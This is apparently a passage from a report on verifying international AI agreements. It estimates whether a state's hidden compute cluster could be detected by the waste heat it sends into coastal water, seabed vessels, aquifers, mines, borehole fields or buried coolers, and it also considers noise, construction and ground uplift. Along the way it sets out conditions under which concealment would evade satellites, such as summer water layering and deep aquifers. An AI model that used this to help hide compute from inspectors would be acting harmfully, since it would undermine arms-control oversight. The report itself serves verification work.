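Start Campus's plan predicts a much weaker effect, with a rise of roughly 0.5 to 1 °C only 30 metres from the outfall, about as much as the sea there varies naturally within a day. Part of the gap probably comes from averaging. Portuguese law limits the rise at that distance to 3 °C as a monthly mean, and the plan uses the average temperature of the whole water column to test compliance. A thin warm layer at the surface barely changes that average but shows up clearly in a thermal image.

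The plan also warns that a verifier could mistake natural warming outside the plume for discharged heat, and that once a planned hydrogen plant starts using the same channels, nobody will be able to tell the two discharges apart.

*Application of satellite infrared data for mapping of thermal plume contamination* (Ahn, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2006) uses satellite images from 1985 to 2003 to map the plume of warm water from the Younggwang nuclear power station in South Korea. In summer the plume reached 70 to 100 km south of the outfall and was about 2 °C warmer than the surrounding sea. In winter it reached 50 to 70 km northwest and was 2 to 4 °C warmer.

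The station generates 5,900 MW of electricity. *Detection of Thermal Plume Signature in and around the Younggwang coastal waters*, a shorter paper by the same team, reports that it uses 17.3 to 19 million tonnes of cooling water a day, warmed by 6 to 9 °C. These figures imply 4,800 to 7,900 MW of heat, or 24 to 40 times the standard case. The true figure is probably higher, since reactors usually reject about twice as much heat as they generate in electricity.

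The reactors may not have supplied all the heat at the far end of the plume. On the rising tide, water over the mudflats along this coast was 5.4 to 8.5 °C warmer than water offshore, and Ahn and colleagues suggest that the ebbing tide may have carried this sun-warmed water out to sea. An energy balance also suggests another source of heat. If the sea surface loses 30 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, as assumed earlier for lakes, 11,000 MW could keep about 180 square kilometres 2 °C warmer. A plume 100 km long would then average less than 2 km across.

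Even so, the case is good evidence that satellites can detect a large surface outfall. The team found no plume in an image from before the station started. Water temperature readings from the two kinds of satellite sensor differed by 1.8 to 3 °C, as much as the plume's signal, but the plume stood out from its surroundings in both sets of images. A verifier looking for an outfall on land can rely on the same kind of contrast, over hundreds of metres instead of tens of kilometres.

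### Computers sealed on the seabed

A data center on the seabed needs no intake or outfall on the shore. Its servers sit in steel vessels, and a cable from land carries electricity and data. In one design, the vessel holds dry nitrogen at normal air pressure, and pipes carry seawater through heat exchangers behind the racks. In another, a liquid that does not conduct electricity fills the vessel, carries heat from the chips to the walls and balances the pressure of the sea. Teague and colleagues found no independent evidence that Subsea Cloud, the American company promoting the liquid-filled design, has a unit operating.

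| Project | In the water | Computers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natick, first phase | 2015, California | 1 rack | very low |
| Natick, second phase | 2018–2020, Orkney | 864 servers | 0.24 MW |
| Highlander, Hainan | since 2023 | about 800 servers in 2 modules | undisclosed |
| Highlander, Shanghai | since 2026 | 192 racks | 2.3 MW |

Microsoft's Project Natick was the first underwater data centre. In its first phase, at a depth of about 11 metres, cooling took only 3 percent of the facility's power. The second phase ran unattended for two years at about 36 metres, and fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed. According to Microsoft's *Project Natick*, that was one eighth of the failure rate of a control group on land. The team attributes the difference to the nitrogen inside the sealed vessel, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and to the absence of people to bump into components.

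The eightfold difference in failure rates is based on few failures. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* reports that six of 855 submerged servers failed and that the control group on land had 135 servers. That implies about eight failures on land, so one or two more or fewer would change the ratio noticeably. Natick also had no AI chips. Its entire capsule drew 240 kW, as much as a single Rubin rack can draw, and the standard case would fill more than 800 such capsules. Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

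The Chinese company Highlander has gone further and plans 100 modules off the island of Hainan. It finished the first of three phases in November 2023, according to *Data hubs advance digital economy* (Wang and Chen, 2025). Its subsidiary HiCloud has reported that the water nearby warmed by less than 1 °C. This is weak evidence about a large cluster, because even at a generous 1 kW each, 800 servers would release only 0.8 MW, 1/250 of the standard case.

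The first phase of the underwater data center in Shanghai has only 2.3 MW, in a single module, and 24 MW is the capacity planned for both phases, as Zhang (2026) makes clear in *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai*. Teague and colleagues also give 2.3 MW for May 2026, and note that the structure is not completely submerged. Tom's Hardware's *China says 'world's first' offshore wind-powered underwater data center* instead describes a 24 MW facility in full operation. The standard case is about 87 times larger than the first phase. HiCloud plans up to 500 MW powered by offshore wind, according to the trade site SeeTao, so the gap could narrow.

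### How much a seabed cluster would warm the surface

Teague and colleagues assume vessels of 2 MW each, larger than any independently verified vessel that is fully submerged. A cluster drawing 150 to 200 MW would need 75 to 100 of them. With 15 to 30 metres between centres, they would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

To estimate the effect at the surface, the study treats the current as a conveyor belt. Water flows past a row of vessels, takes up their heat and mixes it evenly down to some depth:

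temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity × current × width × mixing depth)

For the open coast, the inputs are 200 MW, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres, typical of a sea with a warm summer surface layer. The study then asks how fast the current must be to keep the rise at 0.3 °C:

200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres per second

That is a slow drift, about 0.6 km per hour. Teague and colleagues state that coastal currents are usually much faster, and conclude that a thermal camera would probably miss a cluster on most open coasts. They chose a width narrower than the most compact layout, which makes the predicted temperature rise larger and the conclusion more cautious.

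The calm-water estimate uses a wind-driven drift of only 0.005 metres per second. The other inputs, 150 MW of heat and a width of 300 metres, are chosen to make the warming harder to detect. The surface still warms by 0.7 °C if the heat mixes through all 35 metres of water, and by 2.4 °C if it stays within 10 metres.

| Case | Heat | Current | Width | Mixing depth | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
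| Open coast | 200 MW | 0.17 m/s | 100 m | 10 m | 0.3 °C |
| Calm water, fully mixed | 150 MW | 0.005 m/s | 300 m | 35 m | 0.7 °C |
| Calm water, summer layer | 150 MW | 0.005 m/s | 300 m | 10 m | 2.4 °C |
| Calm water, other inputs as on the open coast | 200 MW | 0.005 m/s | 100 m | 10 m | 10 °C |

The last row, which is not from the study, changes only the current, and the temperature rise is then 33 times as large as on the open coast. Real water would not get that warm, because such a strong plume would rise and spread under its own buoyancy. But the comparison shows that the published range of 0.7 to 2.4 °C is a low estimate for sheltered water, where satellites should have a good chance of detecting the plume.

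### Testing the open-coast result

The formula assumes that heat mixes evenly through the top 10 metres. Warm water tends to float, so the heated layer may be thinner. If all the heat stayed in the top 2 metres at the same current, that water would warm by 1.5 °C, which a thermal camera could detect.

Layering in the water can also hide the heat completely. On many coasts in summer, the surface is several degrees warmer than the bottom. A plume released at the bottom draws in cold water as it rises and may end up only a degree or so warmer than the bottom water. It is then colder and denser than the surface water, so it levels off below the surface, where infrared cameras cannot detect it. In winter the water is often nearly the same temperature throughout, and the plume can rise to the surface. Winter images would therefore be better than summer ones for detecting a seabed cluster.

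The current also varies with the tide, which turns about four times a day along most coasts, and the water slows almost to a stop each time. At 0.05 metres per second, the formula gives a temperature rise of 1 °C. The formula is only a rough guide when conditions change within the hour, but an image taken near slack water is more likely to show the warming than one taken in mid-tide.

The 0.3 °C threshold is also open to question. Teague and colleagues take it from the natural variability of sea temperature, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C in the less variable ocean basins. This measures how much the temperature of the same stretch of sea changes over time, but an analyst looking for a plume compares neighbouring patches of water in one image. These may differ by less than 0.3 °C on a quiet night offshore or by several degrees near mudflats. The right threshold therefore depends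 on the coast and can't come from a basin-wide average.

More importantly, averaging many images can reveal a temperature rise too small to detect in one, as with the river thermometers described earlier. If each image again has a random error of 0.5 °C, and the rise must again be three times the error of the average, detecting a rise of 0.3 °C takes 25 clear images and detecting 0.1 °C takes 225. At nine clear views a year, Landsat 8 would need almost three years to detect the larger rise and 25 years to detect the smaller. The two HotSat satellites, taking two images a day with 60 percent hidden by cloud, would need about a month for the larger rise and about nine months for the smaller.

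Those times are optimistic. The tide moves the plume back and forth, which blurs it in the average, and averaging won't remove a shoal or river mouth that is always slightly warm. Verifiers would need images from before the cluster existed, as the Korean team had for Younggwang, and would have to know roughly where to look.

The 0.17 metres per second figure is best read as the current speed above which a single image would probably miss the heat. The calculation does not show that a prolonged search of one suspected site would also miss it. Nobody has tested either claim on a real seabed heat source of this size, because none exists.

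### Repairs under water

Teague and colleagues see maintenance, rather than power or cooling, as the main obstacle. Their best evidence comes from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. There were 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour.

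Many common faults need a technician on site to reseat a transceiver, the small plug that turns electrical signals into light, or wipe dust from the end of an optical fibre. The nitrogen in a sealed vessel slows corrosion but doesn't help with these optical faults. Nobody can reach them there, so the operator has to route traffic around the fault or lift the whole vessel.

How fast an unattended cluster would lose chips depends on how much hardware each fault disables. At Meta's interruption rate, about a sixth of the chips would be gone after a year if every interruption permanently disabled one chip, and about three quarters if each disabled a server of eight. Both estimates are pessimistic, because software can resolve many interruptions by restarting the job. Natick's low failure rate is somewhat encouraging, but its servers ran independently rather than training one model in sync.

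The network is also harder to build across many vessels. Copper cables between racks reach about 3 metres, and the optical links that usually join servers to the first layer of switches reach about 50 metres. A cluster spread over 9 hectares would be about 300 metres across. Longer optical links exist, but using them adds cost and parts that can fail.

A wealthy state could install many spare chips and links and accept that some will fail. Teague and colleagues think this would be very slow and expensive, and would work only for an operator that valued secrecy above efficiency. Their objection is strongest for a single large training run. In a cluster running many separate copies of a finished model, each fault would stop only one copy, so a verifier shouldn't assume that the repair problem rules out every use of a seabed site.

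Repairs would also reveal the site. Subsea Cloud claims it could recover a vessel in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has demonstrated this at scale. If each of 100 vessels were raised once every two years for repairs or newer chips, a crane ship would visit about once a week. Satellites can detect such a ship even if they can't detect the vessels below it.

### Listening for the transformers

A submerged cluster makes noise for as long as it runs. Its transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the grid frequency. Teague and colleagues estimate the noise at 127 to 147 decibels at a distance of one metre. They start from the 60 to 61 decibels that the industry lists for a transformer of suitable size in air, convert this to the scale used under water, subtract 15 to 25 decibels for the steel hull and add about 20 for the number of vessels. An offshore wind turbine is louder, at about 156 decibels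 on the same scale.

Sound weakens as it spreads. In shallow water the study uses

loss in decibels ≈ 15 × log₁₀(distance in metres)

A hydrophone (underwater microphone) can pick out the hum from shipping noise if the hum is still about 75 decibels when it arrives. The hum can therefore lose 52 to 72 decibels on the way and still be detected, which corresponds to distances of 3 to 60 km. Over long distances, the sea floor absorbs more sound than the formula accounts for, so Teague and colleagues settle on a detection range of 5 to 20 km.

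This range is very uncertain. The source level has a stated error of 15 decibels either way, and by the formula used, 15 decibels changes the distance tenfold. The background level comes from the deep ocean, and coasts are usually noisier. A measurement beside the Shanghai module would greatly narrow the estimate.

Even at 20 km, the hydrophone would have to sit inside the territorial sea, which extends 22 km from the coast. The American network that tracked Soviet submarines across oceans wouldn't help much, because it relies on a layer of deep water that carries sound for hundreds of kilometres, and little noise from a shallow coast enters that layer. An agreement would therefore have to give each side the right to place hydrophones in the other's waters. A state that refused would attract suspicion, though it might have ordinary military reasons for refusing.

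A hum at 100 hertz is also poor evidence of computers, because ships' generators, wind farms, oil platforms and pumping stations produce the same tone. A stationary source that matches no declared installation would justify an inspection by a small underwater drone with sonar, which could map 9 hectares of seabed in a modest number of passes. Sonar would show the vessels even if the operator had switched them off before the inspection, when there would be no plume or hum to detect.

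### Cable ships and shipyards

A seabed cluster is easiest to find during construction. Teague and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. These ships normally broadcast their position. Radar satellites can detect ships through cloud and at night, so an analyst can compare the radar image with the broadcasts and identify any ship that has stopped broadcasting. Sanctions and fisheries inspectors already do this.

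Between 14 and 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could make pressure vessels for data centers. Analysts already follow submarine construction at such yards from satellite images, and an order for a hundred steel cylinders, each many metres long, would be unusual.

This evidence has gaps. The states most able to build a secret cluster own some of these yards and ships, and could assemble the vessels under a roof. A power cable to a cluster looks the same from above as a cable to a wind farm. If underwater data centers become a normal product, ordinary factories may make the vessels routinely, and a large order would no longer stand out. If a state laid its cables before an agreement took effect, inspectors would have only old images to search.

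Teague and colleagues think a cluster is much more likely to be discovered during construction or maintenance than detected by its heat while running. They expect a cheating state to prefer either the disguised industrial building mentioned earlier or an underground site, where technicians can walk up to a broken server. Their ranking seems sound for training, given how often large clusters need repair. It applies less well to a site like Sines, where the computers are on land, staff can reach every rack, and the sea carries away the heat. However, the plume there reaches the surface, and building the intake requires a large excavation.

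## Storing the heat in aquifers and rock

Heat moves so slowly underground that most of it stays near where it went in, whereas a river or a tidal current carries heat away from a site within hours. The ground can absorb 200 MW on the first day, but every month of computing leaves it warmer and less useful as a heat sink.

Engineers put heat underground in three ways. The first uses open wells to draw groundwater from an *aquifer*, a layer of sand, gravel or porous rock that lets water through. The water takes up heat in a heat exchanger and returns underground through other wells. The second recirculates fluid through closed pipes in boreholes, so that only heat passes into the rock. In the third, engineers can pump water from the flooded tunnels of an abandoned mine.

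Jackson, Regnier and Staffell (2024), in *Aquifer Thermal Energy Storage for low carbon heating and cooling*, distinguish systems that store heat in summer and use it in winter from one-way systems that only dump it. A cluster produces the same heat in January as in July, so its system is one-way unless somebody uses the heat.

### Pumping groundwater

As with a river, the system needs 4.8 cubic metres of water per second at a 10 °C rise, or about 17,000 cubic metres an hour. At 150 cubic metres an hour from each well, the operator needs about 115 production wells and the same number to return the water.

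A well's yield depends on the rock. The University of Cambridge's *System Performance* gives a range of 1 to 100 kilograms per second, or 3.6 to 360 cubic metres an hour. One of the largest British systems, which serves the Riverside Quarter housing development in London, is licensed to draw 280 cubic metres an hour from four wells at a time.

| Flow from each production well | Production wells for 200 MW |
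|---|---|
| 70 m³ an hour, as at Riverside Quarter | about 250 |
| 150 m³ an hour | about 115 |
| 360 m³ an hour, the top of the Cambridge range | about 50 |

Fewer wells would be needed if each litre of groundwater carried more heat. A liquid-cooled cluster's heat exchanger could warm 11 °C groundwater by 30 °C, which would cut the number of wells to about 40. The aquifer would still receive the same amount of heat, though, and hot water causes problems underground. *Aquifer thermal energy storage (ATES) for district heating and cooling systems* (Rabani, Maccarini and colleagues, 2026) reports that several high-temperature pilots had technical problems and that only two such systems operate today.

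Pumping would use much less power than a chiller, which would need 40 MW. In *Grid Impact of Reservoir Thermal Energy Storage for Data Center Cooling*, Halloran, Luo and colleagues (2026) assume a pressure drop of 10 bar and pumps that are 80 percent efficient, which would mean 6 MW for the standard case. Jackson and colleagues give 600 kilojoules per cubic metre as the most likely pumping energy, or about 3 MW.

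A supercomputer in Australia already rejects its heat into an aquifer. The Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *Groundwater Cooling System* describes pumping water at about 21 °C from the Mullaloo aquifer through a heat exchanger and reinjecting it. The wells are about 100 metres deep and the water returns at roughly 30 °C, according to *The science*, a page by CSIRO, the research agency that developed the system. CSIRO expected to save 14.5 million litres of water in two years compared with cooling towers. If all of that water would otherwise have evaporated, the system was removing only about 0.55 MW on average, less than 1/350 of the heat in the standard case.

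### When the warm water comes back

The water that returns to the aquifer forms a warm zone around each return well. As pumping continues, the zone grows until warm water reaches the production wells. Engineers call this *thermal breakthrough*. Jackson and colleagues estimate the radius of the warm zone as

R = √(c_w × V ÷ (c_aq × π × L))

V is the volume of water injected, and L is the length of well open to the aquifer. c_w and c_aq are the heat capacities of water and aquifer, about 4.2 and 2.6 megajoules per cubic metre per degree. A well that returns 150 cubic metres an hour injects 1.3 million cubic metres in a year. If 20 metres of the well is open to the aquifer, the warm zone's radius, R, is about 180 metres. The formula ignores conduction and uneven rock, so the true warm zone usually reaches further.

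Dutch regulators require a distance of at least 3R between warm and cold wells, or about 550 metres here. That rule suits a system that reverses its flow every season. For a single pair of wells that always pump in the same direction through still groundwater, the time to breakthrough is roughly

years to breakthrough ≈ ⅓ × (distance between the wells ÷ R)²

where R is the radius after one year. Wells 550 metres apart would last about three years. Neighbouring pairs compete for the same aquifer, so the total area matters more than the layout of any one pair. Through a layer 20 metres thick, the standard case would warm another 12 square kilometres by 10 °C every year.

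A modern cluster could keep running for a time after breakthrough. Rubin racks can use a sink of up to about 37 °C, so groundwater that starts at 11 °C could in principle pass through the heat exchanger three times, entering at 11, 21 and then 31 °C. Older hardware that needs water at 20 °C would need chillers from the second pass.

Ordinary aquifers move far too little water for natural groundwater flow to carry the heat away. Suppose groundwater passes through a layer 20 metres thick at 0.1 cubic metres a day per square metre, which is fairly fast. The layer would have to be about 200 km wide to carry 4.8 cubic metres per second. A thick bed of coarse gravel might carry ten or even fifty times as much water across the same width, but such beds are uncommon.

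Even systems designed to recover their heat have warmed their aquifers. Rabani and colleagues describe a system in Stockholm whose cold wells, after four years, produced water warmer than natural groundwater. In Brussels, an imbalance between heating and cooling raised the lowest temperature in one system's warm wells from 12.5 to 18 °C. The reviewers warn that such an imbalance is hard to correct once a system is running.

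### Flooded mines

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team looking to tap underground ‘thermal batteries’ to cool AI Data centers* lists flooded abandoned mines among promising sources of cooling water. A mine needs fewer new wells than an aquifer because water flows freely through its tunnels.

In the standard case, 10 million cubic metres of mine water would warm by 10 °C in only 24 days. After that, the heat has to soak into the tunnel walls, which absorb it more and more slowly as the rock nearest the water warms. If the water stays 20 °C above the rock's original temperature, each square metre of wall absorbs about 5 watts after a year and half as much after four years.

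To absorb 200 MW at the one-year rate, a mine would need about 40 square kilometres of wall, or roughly 3,000 km of tunnel 4 metres wide and 2.5 metres high. Collapsed workings expose more rock than an open tunnel, so some coalfields may need less tunnel than this. Still, only a very large mine or several linked ones could absorb the heat of the standard case for long, and a verifier could use old mine maps to make a short list of sites to check.

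### Twenty thousand boreholes

Where there is no good aquifer, an operator can drill holes and fit them with closed pipes. A common rule of thumb is that each metre of borehole can shed 50 watts. At that rate, rejecting 200 MW would take 4,000 km of drilling, or 20,000 holes, each 200 metres deep.

Florea (2016) calls the system at Ball State University in Indiana the world's largest district-scale ground-source system. Pollard, Florea and Lange (2016) report in *COUPLED TEMPERATURE AND GEOCHEMICAL MONITORING* that it has more than 3,600 boreholes, 137 to 152 metres deep. That is a little over 500 km of drilling, about an eighth of the rule-of-thumb estimate for the standard case.

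But the rule of thumb describes peak hours in a system that is idle for much of the year. *Fast Gradient-Based Framework for Spatial and Length Optimization of Geothermal Borehole Fields* (2026) simulates a typical load for buildings that need more cooling than heating, using a field of 25 boreholes on a plot 140 metres square. The peak cooling load is 140 kW, but over a year the field takes in only 193 megawatt-hours of heat, an average of 22 kW, and returns 18 megawatt-hours in winter.

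The standard case releases heat steadily throughout the year. The annual total is 1.75 million megawatt-hours, as much as 9,100 of those fields take in. That many fields would have about 227,000 boreholes and cover 178 square kilometres. A state willing to let the ground get much hotter could manage with fewer boreholes and less land, but the amount of heat the rock can hold would then be the limit.

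### How quickly the rock fills up

In a year, 200 MW adds up to 6.3 × 10¹⁵ joules. The volume of rock that this heat warms is

volume = heat ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise)

Winick, Kitz and Adams (2025), in *Reducing Data Center Peak Cooling Demand and Energy Costs*, calculate heat capacities for rock with different amounts of pore space. Saturated rock that is 10 percent pores holds about 2.8 megajoules per cubic metre per degree, about 85 percent of it in the solid rock. For fairly porous rock with air in its pores, a value near 2.2 is reasonable. At these values, one year of heat would warm 0.29 cubic kilometres of dry rock or 0.22 cubic kilometres of saturated rock by 10 °C.

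The boreholes at Carleton College in Minnesota are about 6 metres apart (Fandel, Maxbauer and colleagues, 2025, *Long-Term Monitoring of a Campus-Scale Geothermal Heat Pump System*). At that spacing, 20,000 holes 200 metres deep would enclose 0.144 cubic kilometres, half the volume just given for dry rock. The rock's average temperature would rise by about 20 °C in the first year if it were dry and by 16 °C if it were saturated.

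Little of the heat would escape in that time. Heat spreads through still rock over a distance of roughly √(4 × diffusivity × time), where the diffusivity is the conductivity divided by the heat capacity. *A fast and accurate semi-analytical method to determine the thermal response* (2024) uses a diffusivity of 0.6 millionths of a square metre per second, which gives a distance of 9 metres after one year and 28 metres after ten. The field would be about 850 metres across, so boreholes in the middle would be surrounded only by other warm boreholes. In the same study's simulations of much smaller fields, moving some holes from the interior to the edge starts to help after about two years.

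The pipes also have to be warmer than the rock, or no heat would flow out of them. At 50 watts per metre, fluid returning to the building would be around 10 °C warmer than the field's average temperature. The approach at the CDU adds another 4 °C, so coolant would enter the racks about 14 °C warmer than the field. Suppose the ground starts at 10 °C, as at Carleton, and the rock is saturated. A cluster that needs coolant at 30 °C, a common setting, would lose its cooling after about four and a half months, when the field had warmed by 6 °C. One running at Nvidia's limit of 45 °C could let the field warm by 21 °C, over about 16 months. Chillers could extend either period, but they would use more electricity and add more heat as the field warmed.

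Ten years of operation at the 45 °C limit would take about 1.1 cubic kilometres of saturated rock. A field drilled to 200 metres would have to cover more than 5 square kilometres to provide that volume.

Groundwater moving through the field would remove some of the heat. At Carleton, it seems to carry summer heat away before winter. Fandel and colleagues found no clear long-term warming there and conclude that the ground can absorb much more heat than it can supply. But Carleton has only 210 vertical boreholes. If water crossed the whole depth of the 20,000-hole field at 0.1 cubic metres a day per square metre and warmed by 20 °C, it would remove about 16 MW, or 8 percent of the load.

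### What the largest systems handle

Ground can warm quickly even when the owner plans to take heat back, as it did at Ball State. *The Thermofacies Concept as Applied to District-Scale Ground-Coupled Heat Pumps* (Siliski, Florea and colleagues, 2014) reports that the rock around the system's central monitoring well was 14 to 18 °C warmer by October 2013, about two years after the first part of the system started. Pollard and colleagues later recorded ground above 30 °C at one or more points. Fandel and colleagues also mention steady warming at Stockton College.

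Many commercial buildings in the United States need more cooling than heating. Mello, Oh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Geothermal district energy systems coupled with seasonal underground thermal energy storage* that such loads can build up a long-term heat imbalance underground. The imbalance would be most extreme for a data center that never takes heat back.

Aquifer systems have higher rated capacities. The largest, according to Jackson and colleagues, is at Eindhoven University of Technology, with 36 wells and a capacity of 20 MW, a tenth of the standard case. These capacities are again peak figures. Riverside Quarter can deliver 2.7 MW of cooling but supplies 508 megawatt-hours a year, an average of 0.06 MW. The table compares annual totals, using figures from Rabani and colleagues for the aquifer systems.

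| System | Size | Heat or cooling in a year | Standard case as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated borehole field | 25 boreholes | 193 MWh taken in | about 9,100 |
| Riverside Quarter, London | 8 wells | 508 MWh of cooling | about 3,500 |
| High Tech Campus, Eindhoven | 32 wells | 4,494 MWh of cooling | about 390 |
| All aquifer systems worldwide | over 3,000 systems | over 2.5 million MWh of heating and cooling | about 0.7 |

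One hidden cluster would thus put about 70 percent as much energy into the ground as all the world's aquifer systems move in and out of it combined.

Selling the heat would restore the balance, but it would not be discreet. A simulated aquifer system in Paris delivers 54,000 megawatt-hours a year to about 7,500 households. At that rate per household, using all the standard case's heat would take more than 240,000 households, connected to the source by a network of hot-water pipes.

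### Underground cooling for data centers

*New research points to groundwater as tool for cooling data centers* (2026), from the American groundwater industry's association (NGWA), reports on a study which concluded that the main barriers to aquifer storage for data centers are economic and institutional rather than technical. The study proposes storing summer heat for use in winter and winter cold for use in summer. Although its conclusion sounds more favourable than these figures, it doesn't support putting heat underground without ever removing it.

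*NLR Analysis Identifies Reservoir Thermal Energy Storage as a Solution* (Halusker, 2025) describes a simulation by the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US government lab, of 20 years of operation at a 5 MW data center in Colorado. Four wells 275 metres deep supplied cold water in summer. This system also depends on cold air, because dry coolers chilled the underground store again each winter. In peak summer it had a COP of 16.5, compared with 2.4 for ordinary chillers. The project also studied sites of 30 and 70 MW.

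NLR's *Project Phase 1 Report* (2026) covers data centers of up to 1,000 MW, with underground stores from 4 to more than 1,000 gigawatt-hours. The baseline cooling plant uses dry coolers, with chillers added in hot weather, and the store provides part of the cooling at peak hours. Halloran and colleagues also model a 1,000 MW load with dry coolers, air-cooled chillers and an underground store. An analyst would see much the same outdoor machinery that reveals an ordinary site.

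Without coolers, a 1,000 gigawatt-hour store would fill in about seven months under the standard case. Seasonal storage can even require more outdoor plant, because coolers that ran only in the colder half of the year would have to reject 400 MW to remove both the stored heat and the current load.

None of these large designs has been built yet. *Computing Facilities Can Save Big and Keep Cool by Looking Underground* (Bersine, 2026) reports that four national laboratories began a three-year project in 2026 that aims to develop commercial-scale demonstration sites. Those sites should provide the first good measurements of how much heat a data center can store underground. A verifier could use those measurements to test the estimates here.

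### What reaches the surface

Although the rock becomes hot, a thermal camera would see very little of it. The heat flowing up through still rock is

heat flow = conductivity × temperature difference ÷ depth

If rock at a depth of 50 metres is 20 °C warmer, and its conductivity is 2.5 watts per metre per degree, 1 watt per square metre flows up to the surface. At the heat loss assumed earlier for open ground, 15 watts per square metre per degree, this would eventually warm the surface by a little under 0.1 °C. The surface would take 11 to 18 years to warm by even half that much.

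| Depth of rock 20 °C warmer | Heat reaching the surface | Surface warming | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1 W/m² | under 0.1 °C | 11 to 18 years |
| 10 m | 5 W/m² | 0.3 °C | 5 to 9 months |
| 2 m | 25 W/m² | 1.7 °C | 1 to 2 weeks |

A satellite search for warm ground above a deep aquifer is close to hopeless. Confirming the 50-metre signal would take about 460 clear images, or about 50 years of Landsat, by the same averaging calculation used for the sea. Even then, the signal would be smaller than the effect of lasting differences in soil moisture and vegetation.

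Borehole fields are easier to detect than that, because their pipes normally start just below the surface and warm the ground along their whole length. If rock 10 metres down were 20 °C warmer, the extra heat could melt snow holding about 130 millimetres of water over a hundred days, or roughly half a metre of settled snow. Where it snows, a bare rectangle almost a kilometre across would stand out in an ordinary photograph after a moderate winter.

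### Drilling, springs and moving ground

Finished wells are inconspicuous. Jackson and colleagues describe them as 20 to 70 centimetres wide and small enough to fit under access covers. Construction is harder to hide, because the aquifer version needs some 230 wells, spread over many square kilometres and joined by pipes that together carry as much water as the river intake described earlier.

A field of 20,000 boreholes would be an even larger building site. At two days per hole, a hundred rigs would need more than a year to drill it. Holes 15 centimetres wide, as at Carleton, would produce about 70,000 cubic metres of crushed rock. The drilling would cover 0.72 square kilometres, about a hundred football pitches, and archived satellite images could show the rigs long after they had left. Oil, gas and ordinary geothermal companies also drill in rows, so the images would give the verifier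 a reason to ask questions but wouldn't establish what the holes were for.

The ground may also move. Rock expands by about ten millionths of its length for each degree, so

uplift ≈ 0.00001 × thickness × temperature rise

Warming a borehole field 200 metres thick by 20 °C would raise the ground by about 4 centimetres, probably somewhat more because the surrounding rock keeps it from expanding sideways. Radar satellites can measure ground movement of a few millimetres a year on suitable surfaces by comparing repeated passes. The swelling would appear within the first year or so, whereas heat from deep rock takes decades to reach the surface. Warming an aquifer 20 metres thick by 10 °C would raise the ground by only 2 millimetres, which seasonal changes in groundwater could easily hide.

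These are calculations for uniform rock, and nobody has built a field large enough to check them. Some clays shrink when they warm, which would reduce or reverse the uplift.

Pumping can also move the ground. Rabani and colleagues recount that aquifer storage began in the 1960s, when people injected surface water to slow the sinking of the land around Shanghai and noticed that the water kept its temperature for months. A system that returns all its water removes none from the aquifer overall, so the land should not sink across the whole area. If the sediment is soft, though, the land can still sink near the production wells and rise near the return wells. Clogging also shut down many early systems. An operator whose return wells clogged would have to discharge the water elsewhere, perhaps into a stream.

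Springs and private wells respond sooner to pressure than to heat. Pumping 17,000 cubic metres an hour could reduce or stop the flow of springs near the production wells within weeks or months, while the warm water might advance only tens of metres a year. At 60 metres a year, it would take about 17 years to reach a spring 1 km away. A change in flow would therefore be the earlier sign that pumping was affecting a spring, although drought and irrigation cause similar changes.

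Groundwater chemistry is currently less promising. At Ball State, Pollard and colleagues found that water from warmer wells in the newer part of the field contained less carbon-13. The pattern did not hold across the warmer samples from the older part.

### Heat that outlasts the cluster

Rock takes decades or centuries to return to its natural temperature after a shutdown, while a river does so within a day. If a borehole field 200 metres thick had warmed by 20 °C, in ground with little water flow, the rock in the middle would still be about 18 °C above its natural temperature fifty years after the shutdown. Even a 20-metre-thick aquifer that had warmed by 10 °C would still be more than 1 °C too warm at its centre by then.

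Inspectors could easily measure either. Fibre-optic cables in five of Carleton's boreholes record the temperature every 25 centimetres with a resolution of 0.1 °C. Seasonal changes there fade out at a depth of about 10 metres, and undisturbed ground below that stays near 10 °C all year, so a hot summer can't explain warm rock at 100 metres. Where groundwater flows quickly, it carries the heat downstream, and inspectors would need holes along the flow path. The 72 monitoring points in and around Ball State's fields have recorded such warm plumes spreading.

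Heat also accumulates in the rock, so inspectors could estimate how much energy the site had released by mapping the warm volume and multiplying it by the heat capacity and the temperature rise. For example, 0.144 cubic kilometres of saturated rock that is 16 °C warmer than its surroundings holds about one year of heat from the standard case. The estimate would be too low if some heat had already leaked away. No other sink considered so far allows such an estimate, which a verifier could use to put a rough lower limit on the computing a hidden cluster had done.

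All of this requires access to the site, or at least to ground close beside it, because conduction carries heat only a few tens of metres in a decade. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often substitute for verification technology that does not yet exist. Drilling to check for warm rock is a good example, since it uses ordinary equipment but needs the host state's permission.

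Inspectors would also have to rule out other sources of heat. Ball State's rock is warm because the university uses it to cool its buildings, and a landfill or a burning coal seam can heat the ground too. For a declared geothermal system, inspectors could compare its records of how much heat it has handled with the total in the rock.

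## Blowing the heat out of buried dry coolers

Heat builds up in the rock around a site but not in the air above it, because wind and rising currents soon carry warm air away. A state could therefore still use the air as its heat sink and put the dry coolers, the fan-driven radiators that normally stand outdoors, in an underground chamber. This hides the machines, but the air they need still has to come down from the surface and go back up.

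### How much air, and how large the openings

If the air warms by 15 °C, removing 200 MW of heat takes about 11,000 cubic metres of air per second. If it moves at 10 metres per second, the intake and the exhaust each need openings totalling 1,100 square metres, equal to a square 33 metres on a side.

Letting the air get hotter reduces the airflow needed, but the air can't get hotter than the water that heats it, and the hottest water a Rubin cluster sends out is about 51 °C. If the outside air is at 15 °C, it can warm by at most 36 °C. Even that rise would require 4,600 cubic metres of air per second and an infinitely large radiator.

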